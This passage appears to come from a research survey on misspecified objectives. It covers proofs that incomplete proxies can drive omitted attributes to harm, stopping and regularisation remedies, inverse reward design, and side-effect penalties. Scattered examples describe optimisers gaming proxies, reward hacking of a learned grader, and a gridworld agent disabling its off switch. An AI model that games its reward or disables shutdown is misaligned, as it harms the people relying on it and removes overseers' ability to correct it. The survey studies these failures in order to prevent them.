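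METR found that the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The improvement between the Claude models is some evidence that training on tests does not steadily reduce code quality. But developers may have added quality to their rewards or training examples in the meantime, so it does not show that training on tests alone is harmless.

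METR suggests that language models could grade the qualities that tests miss. If those grades are reliable enough to serve as a reward, they may close the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge. But when DeepSeek trained a language model against a learned grader that predicted which answers people would find helpful, the predicted helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training.

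## When an omission must do harm

Some omissions in these cases were harmful, as when a robot rewarded only for speed wasted energy, and others were harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which an omission must do harm, whatever method the search uses. They illustrate an incomplete wish with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgot about food, and starved.

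### Attributes under a shared limit

In their model, the world has L attributes, each a number, and a person's utility, U, rises with every one of them. (Energy use would enter as energy saved.) A machine changes the world step by step to increase a proxy for U that includes fewer than L attributes. Some combinations of attribute values are impossible because of a feasibility limit, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of all the values. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

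Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

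Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, for a total of 16. As it shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues past this point because the proxy can still grow. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

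### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if the optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose one of them ended above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state was not final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since the theorem does not depend on how much anyone minds an attribute being at its floor.

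Theorem 2 is about utility. Take an invented world with two attributes, where utility is s₁ + s₂, the limit is exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, and the proxy is s₁ alone. Along the limit, the values are:

| s₁ (the proxy) | s₂ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.68 | −3.65 | −2.97 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

The proxy can never reach 0.6931, the natural logarithm of 2. As it gets closer, s₂ falls without bound, which makes utility fall too.

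The theorem generalises this to any level of utility, however low. A machine that maximises the proxy will end at or below that level if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the example, utility ends below −5 if s₂ can fall below about −5.7.

This holds for every incomplete proxy if, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The example meets this condition. Neither attribute can exceed 0.69, so if utility is at least −5, neither can be below −5.7.

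The proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. The set of feasible states with utility of at least −5 is closed and bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the machine can still raise the proxy a little by lowering an omitted attribute. The best proxy value overall is therefore higher than the best value available with utility of at least −5. A machine that keeps approaching the overall best must eventually pass that lower value, and from then on utility is below −5.

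The condition is also necessary. If the limit in the example were the straight line s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2, the machine could trade one unit of s₂ for one of s₁ forever, and utility would stay at 2. The damage comes from trades that get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. At the top of the table, the sensitivity is 2.7 for s₁ and 0.6 for s₂, so moving budget to s₁ raises utility. Both sensitivities are 1 when s₁ is 0. When s₁ is 0.6, moving budget from s₂ to s₁ gains 0.55 utility per unit and loses 5.6.

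### Which of the cases fit

The evolved formulas of Langdon and Banzhaf are close to a textbook case of Theorem 1. The objective omitted brevity, and all ten runs with the larger population ended at the program's size limit, which was the floor for brevity. The robot that Escontrela and colleagues rewarded only for its task also seems to fit, since it used far more energy to match the commanded speed slightly better. Kirchner and colleagues found competition when they added an attribute rather than omitting one, as making a language model's solutions easier to check lowered accuracy somewhat.

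Other cases break the model's assumption that every attribute draws on the same budget. Removing a spare brick from one of Funes's cranes would usually have freed nothing that could raise the score. Following human conventions in Diplomacy need not put an agent at a disadvantage if its partners follow them too. Several penalties that engineers usually add by hand fell in Fu and colleagues' robot even though the objective left them out. In the model, an omitted attribute can improve for a while if the machine starts well inside the limit, but once the budget runs out, any improvement in it lowers the proxy.

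The retina networks of Clune and colleagues are a more direct counterexample to the model, since adding a penalty for wiring made them better at the original task. Theorem 2 assumes that the search finds the highest possible proxy value, in which case an extra term can't raise it. Without the penalty, Clune and colleagues' search often fell short of that value, as did the training of Mysore and colleagues' oscillating agents.

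How close to perfect the machine must be to do harm depends on the example. In the invented world, a machine that starts at s₁ = −1 can raise the proxy by at most 1.69. Utility falls back to its starting level of −0.51 only when s₁ reaches 0.49, which is 88% of the way to the maximum. A weaker machine that never got past that point would leave the person no worse off than at the start. A perfect machine would also do no harm if s₂ could not fall below −1, because it would have to stop at the same point.

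Some properties have a limit on how bad they can get. A model that mixes languages can at worst write none of its reasoning in the reader's language, which is inconvenient. But in the lens search that Lehman and colleagues describe, nothing limited how thick a lens could become.

### Holding attributes still, or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. The first is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy scores the included attributes as the person would with the omitted ones fixed at those values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The machine then can't do harm, but it may not do much good. It can raise utility from −1 to 0 if it starts at s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 0, which is inside the limit. It can't move if it starts at the first row of the table, which is on the limit.

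The requirement is hard to meet because a designer who could list everything that has to stay constant could probably have put it in the proxy. Researchers have tried to avoid needing such a list by restricting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult to do reliably.

The second remedy is to let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the machine destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers an omitted attribute only as much as the gain in the proxy requires.

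The person should then put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy raises utility, because the machine moves budget from what the person cares about less to what they care about more. This guarantee is local, so the person must inspect often relative to the machine's speed. In the invented world, inspecting after every 0.2 increase in s₁ would stop the machine at 0, the best possible point. If the person instead inspected after every 0.75 increase, they would first see s₁ at −0.25 and correctly judge that it is still the more sensitive attribute. They would next find it at 0.5, with utility at −0.55, slightly worse than at the start.

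Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each inspection, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine holds the rest fixed. In the recommendation example, the machine could first trade well-being against revenue until both reached 5, then do the same with diversity and engagement. The total would be 20, the highest possible, though the proxy never included more than two attributes at a time.

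All of this requires a person who knows how much each attribute matters in the current state, even if they could not have written it all down in advance. It also requires a machine that does not interfere with the inspections. Covariant parsimony pressure is a modest working example of a revised score. It recalculates the penalty on program length in every generation, but it uses a formula instead of a person's inspections, and length is easy to measure.

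### Paying less for what can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better. Paying factory workers per item can similarly lead them to sacrifice quality or neglect the machines.

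In the main version of their model, the burden of work on an employee depends only on total attention, not on how the employee divides it. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between tested and untested skills, and the value to the school is the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary, the teacher has no reason to prefer either and is willing to split the time equally, as the school asks, for a value of 25. A bonus for test scores, however small, makes each tested hour worth more to the teacher than each untested one. The teacher then spends all ten hours on tested skills, and the value drops to zero, where it stays even if the bonus leads the teacher to work twelve hours.

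Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well and employees respond strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. They suggest this is one reason performance pay is less common than simpler theories predict. This is consistent with how a publication may pay freelance writers by the word but staff reporters a salary.

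Employers can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, or divide the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar division for language models, in which the model reasons freely and then writes a separate explanation for people to check.

A fixed wage, however, has no direct counterpart in a search. The wage works only because employees will do some useful work without a bonus, whereas an evolutionary algorithm with no score changes at random. The nearest equivalent is to keep the score but limit how far the search optimizes it, either by stopping early or by keeping the result close to some known behaviour.

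### Stopping early

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results.

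The figure is specific to these environments, and blending two random rewards differs from leaving a term out. But the figure shows that a wrong proxy often does no harm of this kind, even under strong optimisation, when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions don't hold.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. If the directions of the true reward and the proxy are less than 90° apart, following the proxy from inside the solid raises both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

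A two-dimensional version has a true reward of x + y, a proxy of x, and a limit of 2x + y ≤ 4. Starting from zero, the search increases x until it reaches the limit at x = 2, and the true reward rises from 0 to 2. To increase x further, the search has to move along the limit, lowering y by 2 for each unit of x, so the true reward falls by 1 for every unit the proxy gains.

The turn also slows the proxy down. Before it, each unit of distance adds 1 to x, and afterwards only 0.45. Karwowski and colleagues base their stopping rule on this. For a proxy scaled as in the example, the search should stop when

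proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ

where θ is the largest angle that the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. Here the actual angle is 45° and its sine is 0.71, so the search stops at the limit, with the true reward at its peak.

In their experiments the rule prevented every fall, but the lost reward averaged between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The rule gives up this much because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ, including the worst. If the limit were x + 2y ≤ 2 instead, sliding along it would lose only half a unit of y for each unit of x gained, so the true reward would keep rising, and the proxy would gain 0.89 per unit of distance. A designer who knew the angle was 45° would continue, but one who knew only that it was at most 70°, with a sine of 0.94, would stop and lose the remaining reward. If the designer's bound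 on the angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Occasional expert judgements of the true reward could help to estimate the angle.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A designer may find it easier to describe ordinary behaviour than to estimate an angle. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that people choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under some base policy, such as normal human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys in ordinary traffic. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulation to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

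The correlation held for behaviour that human drivers show, and they almost never park on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy that stays close enough to the base policy keeps some of the benefit:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. r is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the base policy does, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

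With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If another policy gets the same proxy gain with a χ² of 4, the formula allows a true loss of up to 0.25. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the policy's behaviour becomes more unusual, which raises χ², and it shrinks faster when the correlation is weaker.

The measure covers the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single action, but over many steps it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Many developers of language models penalise only the difference in actions, as Jacob and colleagues did with their Diplomacy agent. For a chatbot that gives only one response, the two measures are equivalent.

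In three of the simulations, the median true rewards over five runs were:

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The last column gives the results of training on the true reward. In all three, training on the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy, while training with the penalty did better than it. For traffic and glucose, the improvement with the penalty was about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real designer could not choose it that way.

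The pandemic simulation has the plainest omission of the three. Its policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The penalty achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement. Like holding attributes fixed, staying near the base policy probably stops political cost from getting much worse but gives the search no reason to reduce it.

### How much information a safe score needs

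These safeguards limit the search. The alternative is to write a better score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much better it would have to be. They study a machine that has an accurate model of its environment and finds the best policy for its score. The score depends only on outcomes, not on how the machine brings them about.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what a policy chosen without any information would achieve. In their model, the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

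Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe score must contain:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

D depends on how rare good outcomes are, and it grows as the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal falls further below the safety threshold. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable machine could achieve for any single outcome. If p is one in a million, the score has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes, because the designer cannot know in advance which of them will be possible.

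The bound depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose outcomes have values up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not an absurd amount. Marklund and colleagues consider much rarer safe outcomes. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, which would bring the total to millions or billions of terabytes.

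The theorem also assumes that nothing about one outcome's value can be inferred from another's. People and neural networks do generalise, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that the bound could remain just as large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are all possible or all impossible together. This seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running and nobody is hurt". A capable machine could nearly always find a way to reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to D. Whether the conclusion holds for real systems depends largely on whether human preferences divide outcomes into a few broad groups or a vast number of small ones.

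Limiting the machine helps in this model too. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given any information at all, some combination of a score and a limit on optimisation does better than a policy chosen without information. This result requires that some of the best policies chosen without information turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right limit. The theorems also don't cover a model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, as they do with most language models.

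The bound applies to a score that the designer fixes before the machine learns about its environment. If the machine can ask about an outcome when it becomes possible, the designer doesn't need to write instructions in advance for the millions of outcomes that never become possible.

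## How a machine can interpret a missing term

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a box-moving robot whose reward has no term for the vase in its way. The missing term could mean that the designer doesn't care about the vase. The designer may instead have a preference about the vase that was left out of the reward, in which case the robot should treat that preference as unknown. Or the designer may have left the vase out because it was fine where it was, in which case the robot should leave it alone.

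Ordinary optimisation always gives a missing term a weight of zero, as if the designer didn't care about that property. Researchers have built methods for the other two interpretations and tested them mostly in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only maps with dirt and grass, but the finished robot encounters lava. Her reward gives no meaningful value for lava, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

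Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on the maps she had in mind, and assumes nothing about other maps. The probability of each candidate for the true reward is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of candidate weights, one for each feature of the terrain, and P(w) is its prior probability. φ counts how much of each feature the robot meets on Alice's maps when it follows the written reward, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if the weights in w are the true ones. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it rates every behaviour highly.

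Suppose Alice's map has a path of 10 dirt squares and a short cut of 8 squares, 4 of them grass. The robot loses 1 point for every square it crosses. Alice can add a penalty of 1 point per grass square, which sends the robot along the path, or leave it out, which sends the robot across the grass. She adds it. If she minds grass that much, the path is worth −10 to her and the short cut −12. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −10 and −8. With β at 1, she would add the penalty 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A robot that initially considered the two cases equally likely can therefore be 88% sure that she minds grass.

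The robot ends up fairly sure about the weight on grass. Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, and the robot's probabilities for that weight don't change.

A robot with that uncertainty can still cross the lava. Suppose each square gives a reward of −1, and a lava square is equally likely to add +20 or −20. The robot can reach its target over 6 squares, one of them lava, or over 10 squares of dirt. The two possible lava values average to zero, so the expected totals are −6 and −10. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, just as the literal robot does. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case among the likely candidates. The totals become −26 and −10, so the robot takes the dirt route.

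They acknowledge that the machine would also go round a pot of gold. They expect asking the designer about unfamiliar terrain to be more useful than always avoiding it.

In the simulations, the design-time map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This also held when the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Lava produced readings that the reward had not been written to handle. The task became much harder when Alice's reward used a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target. The classifier could label lava as a target, and both kinds of robot did worse.

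Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the method can't prevent side effects if Alice's reward was already wrong for her own maps. If a vase stood in her test room and her reward sent the robot through it, the formula would even count this as evidence that she didn't mind the vase being broken.

One partial remedy is to consider more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as evidence of the true reward. This reduced the designers' work and improved the robot's performance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to come from a different set of functions than the written reward, so the true reward can include features the designer had no way to write down.

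### Penalties for side effects

If the vase was fine where it was, the robot needs a reason to leave it there. Amodei and colleagues suggested building in a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Krakovna and colleagues express a similar idea as a penalty:

total reward = task reward − k × deviation from a baseline

The robot's current situation is compared with a baseline, such as the state of the room at the start. The weight k should be large enough that the robot won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that a cooking robot can still break eggs for an omelette.

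Instead of listing everything that should stay the same, these methods measure what the robot can still do. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is

deviation = average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R is 1 if the robot is already in situation s, shrinks slightly with each step it would need to get there, and is 0 if it can never get there. In a room with ten squares and one vase, the robot can be on any square with the vase intact or broken, which makes 20 situations. Breaking the vase makes the ten situations with an intact vase unreachable, so if R doesn't shrink with each step, the deviation is 10/20 = 0.5. Older penalties for irreversible actions were at their maximum after any irreversible change, so once an agent had broken one vase, the penalty gave it no reason to avoid breaking more.

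Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the situations with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the future reward the robot could collect by taking the action and then pursuing goal i, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the reward it could collect if it did nothing for one step first. Suppose three goals are worth 10, 6 and 8 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 9 after breaking the vase. Ignoring sign, the changes add up to 4, and the values after doing nothing add up to 24, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 4/24, or about 0.11.

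Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. They suggest this works because the values of different goals are correlated. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and probably with whatever the designer forgot.

As with the third goal, the penalty counts increases as well as decreases in what the robot can achieve. A robot that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that lets itself be switched off, so a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage it. In one test, a version that counted only decreases disabled the switch, while the version that counted both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting increases can also discourage changes people would welcome.

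### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in a gridworld with a conveyor belt. In one version, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. In the other, it carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the robot only has to reach a certain square. With relative reachability and a small cost for each step, the results were:

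| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Sushi on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The situation at the start | Saves the vase | Takes the sushi away from the customer |
| The situation if the robot had never acted | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Leaves the sushi alone |
| The situation if the robot had skipped its last action | Saves the vase | Leaves the sushi alone |

If the baseline is the starting situation, the robot receives a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because situations with uneaten sushi become unreachable. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi.

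In the baseline, where the robot never acts, the vase breaks. Suppose that after the rescue, the robot is five steps away from the situation with the broken vase. With a discount of 1% per step, the reachability of that situation is 0.95, compared with 1 in the baseline, so saving the vase counts as a small loss at every later step. The robot is rewarded for the rescue only once, so it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Without the discount, relative reachability doesn't cause this, because a robot with an intact vase can still reach every situation with a broken one.

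Comparing each action with skipping it avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so its breaking becomes part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen if the robot took the action and then did nothing more, and compare that with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing more.

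Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case that this repair misses. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted, where the vase is intact. But the same baseline made the robot put the rescued vase back on the belt.

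Doing nothing may not be a sensible default. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and spilled coffee doesn't count as damage compared with a crash.

### Larger environments

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of situations, so a world with only 1,000 situations has a million pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs to learn only one value function per goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied this method to SafeLife, a game with billions of situations. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The reward ignored green cells, and damage to them counted as a side effect.

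They used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number, and that number served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares agents trained with the penalty and agents trained by the same algorithm without it:

| Task | Side effects with the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
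| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty helped in every task, though by very different amounts. In a separate set of runs on the first task, it removed only about half of the side effects. The agents also played the levels they had trained on, so these results are weak evidence of how well the penalty would work on new levels.

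With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused less damage in two of the tasks where nothing else was changing. But it also earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random. When the weight on attainable utility preservation was too large, the agent stopped moving, much as a walking robot does when the penalty on its energy use is too large.

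*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to choose the weight, λ. It replaces the learned values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To use the guarantee, someone must be able to recognise an undesirable outcome when it occurs.

### Evidence in an arranged room

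A penalty on all changes also penalizes the ones people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tries to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones by asking how a room came to be the way it is. People have usually acted in the room before the robot arrives, so its condition is evidence of what they want.

Their algorithm looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely:

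P(state | reward) = Σ P(past and state | reward)

The sum includes every past that could have led to the state. Suppose someone who doesn't mind breaking a vase would walk through it half the time when crossing the room, and someone who does mind would always walk around it. After five crossings, an intact vase is 32 times as likely if the person minds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, from which a robot can infer that it should keep off the carpet.

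The method can also recommend action. In one gridworld, a toy train runs on batteries, and the robot is rewarded only for reaching a door. Alice started with two batteries. Now one is left, and the train is running. Relative reachability treats using the last battery as a side effect, so the robot lets the train stop. Shah and colleagues' algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, so the robot replaces the battery. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because that explains the missing battery almost as well as her wanting the train to run.

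Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere with natural changes because it starts from the room as the robot finds it. But in a test with a moving train, the method put no weight on the train's position. A simple penalty on changes, by contrast, made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in place.

An intact vase is no evidence that Alice wanted it intact if she would never have gone near it. In a room where her route lay far from the vase, the algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given her starting point and considered every possible one, the robot avoided the vase, because some of the routes would have taken her past it. The method also can't detect a preference that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the air.

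Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm hand-written features and complete knowledge of how each gridworld worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and moved to simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. From a single state, their algorithm could reproduce the skill that had produced it. These tasks are considerably more complex than gridworlds, but the state came from a policy already optimal for that one skill, and a room that several people have lived in for years would be much harder to interpret.

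### Gaps in contracts

Employers have the same difficulty with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) imagine hiring a person to carry the boxes under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases. The mover still walks round the vase. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and a mover who ignores them may have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.

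Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time. The parties leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete rewards are just as routine and largely unavoidable.

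Custom gives more specific guidance than a rule against side effects. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the robot should probably break the vase to save time. If those people consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it would harm their recovery, it may be better for the robot to leave the vase intact. A penalty that measures only what the robot can still do would be the same in both cases.

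One proposal is that a machine should predict whether a community would judge an action wrong and, if so, reduce its own reward for that action. The machine would have to learn to interpret the community's norms rather than have designers write them in, because norms vary so much between places and situations that a full list would be as impossible as a complete contract.

This is a research proposal without an experiment. A human mover already has reasons to avoid disapproval, such as keeping a job, but the designer of a machine has to choose how much weight it gives to disapproval.

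### Properties the machine does not represent

Suppose the robot carrying boxes has a camera but no microphone, its model of the world doesn't include sound, and someone is asleep next door. Inverse reward design kept robots out of lava without a lava detector because lava changed their sensor readings. But noisy and quiet routes give this robot the same readings, so it has no reason to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a related warning that if the robot in their own gridworld saw terrain only as colour values, probably no reward in the simple form they use could represent what Alice wants.

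The penalties for side effects would also miss the noise, because after a box crashes to the floor, the robot can still reach every arrangement of boxes it could reach before and achieve its auxiliary goals just as well. A penalty might count a later consequence, such as the neighbour coming in and blocking the way, but only if the robot's model could predict it.

The room may contain evidence, such as felt pads under the chairs. But Shah and colleagues' algorithm can only weight the features it has. Without a feature for noise, it could infer at most that Alice likes felt pads, much as it inferred that she dislikes batteries.

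A deaf mover couldn't hear the crash either, but would know that dropped boxes are loud and that people expect quiet at night. Custom can therefore guide a worker on a property the worker can't perceive, provided the worker has some idea of it. A robot that can't perceive the property would need to learn about it from something other than its sensors.

### Unstated requirements and language models

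Language models learn from human writing, which covers most of the properties people care enough about to mention, so they are less likely than a robot in a gridworld to lack the relevant concept. But a model that can explain why a mover should avoid breaking a vase may still fail to follow the same norm in its own work.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to language models. It argues that gaps are unavoidable because nobody can list every possible output and give each one the right reward. It also says that the specific implications for aligning language models "remain underexplored".

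METR's reviews of AI-written code provide some indirect evidence. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems, which would mean the models could meet a project's standards but didn't do so unprompted. One could check this by giving a model the same tasks with and without the standards written out. If it fails only when they are missing, it can meet the standards but didn't infer that it should. If it fails both times, a better reading of the instructions wouldn't help.

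## Is leaving a property out a design choice?

A machine could interpret a missing term more reliably if it knew whether the designer had left it out on purpose. Designers often make no conscious decision about such a term, but one can argue that they choose all the same:

1. Every candidate has some value of the property, whether or not anyone measures it.
2. Leaving the property out of the score gives it a weight of zero, so the search will accept any loss of it for any gain in the score.
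3. The designer could have given it a different weight.
4. Leaving it out is therefore a choice about how much of the property to give up.

Suppose a self-driving car is rewarded only for progress towards its destination. Every journey has some level of passenger comfort, but the reward doesn't account for it, so training will favour any amount of sharp braking that saves a second. The designer could have subtracted points for sharp braking but did not.

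Amodei and colleagues come close to this conclusion with their remark about indifference. But the indifference they describe is a property of the objective, not its designer, and someone who cares a great deal about vases can still write an objective that ignores them. Amodei and colleagues mention making each designer responsible for capturing side effects, then look for a general approach that could work across tasks.

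*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward function. One is to look for missing attributes, and the paper recommends adding any that are found. It treats a missing attribute as a warning rather than proof of a fault, and it doesn't claim that the designer chose to leave the attribute out.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) approaches the question from ethics and reads the passage in Amodei and colleagues as an implicit admission that the problem is not only technical, since an agent that is very good at one thing may be unable to estimate how its actions affect other people's interests and values. If so, someone should decide whether to leave a property out, but this doesn't show that anyone made that decision.

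### Crash rates that driving rewards accept
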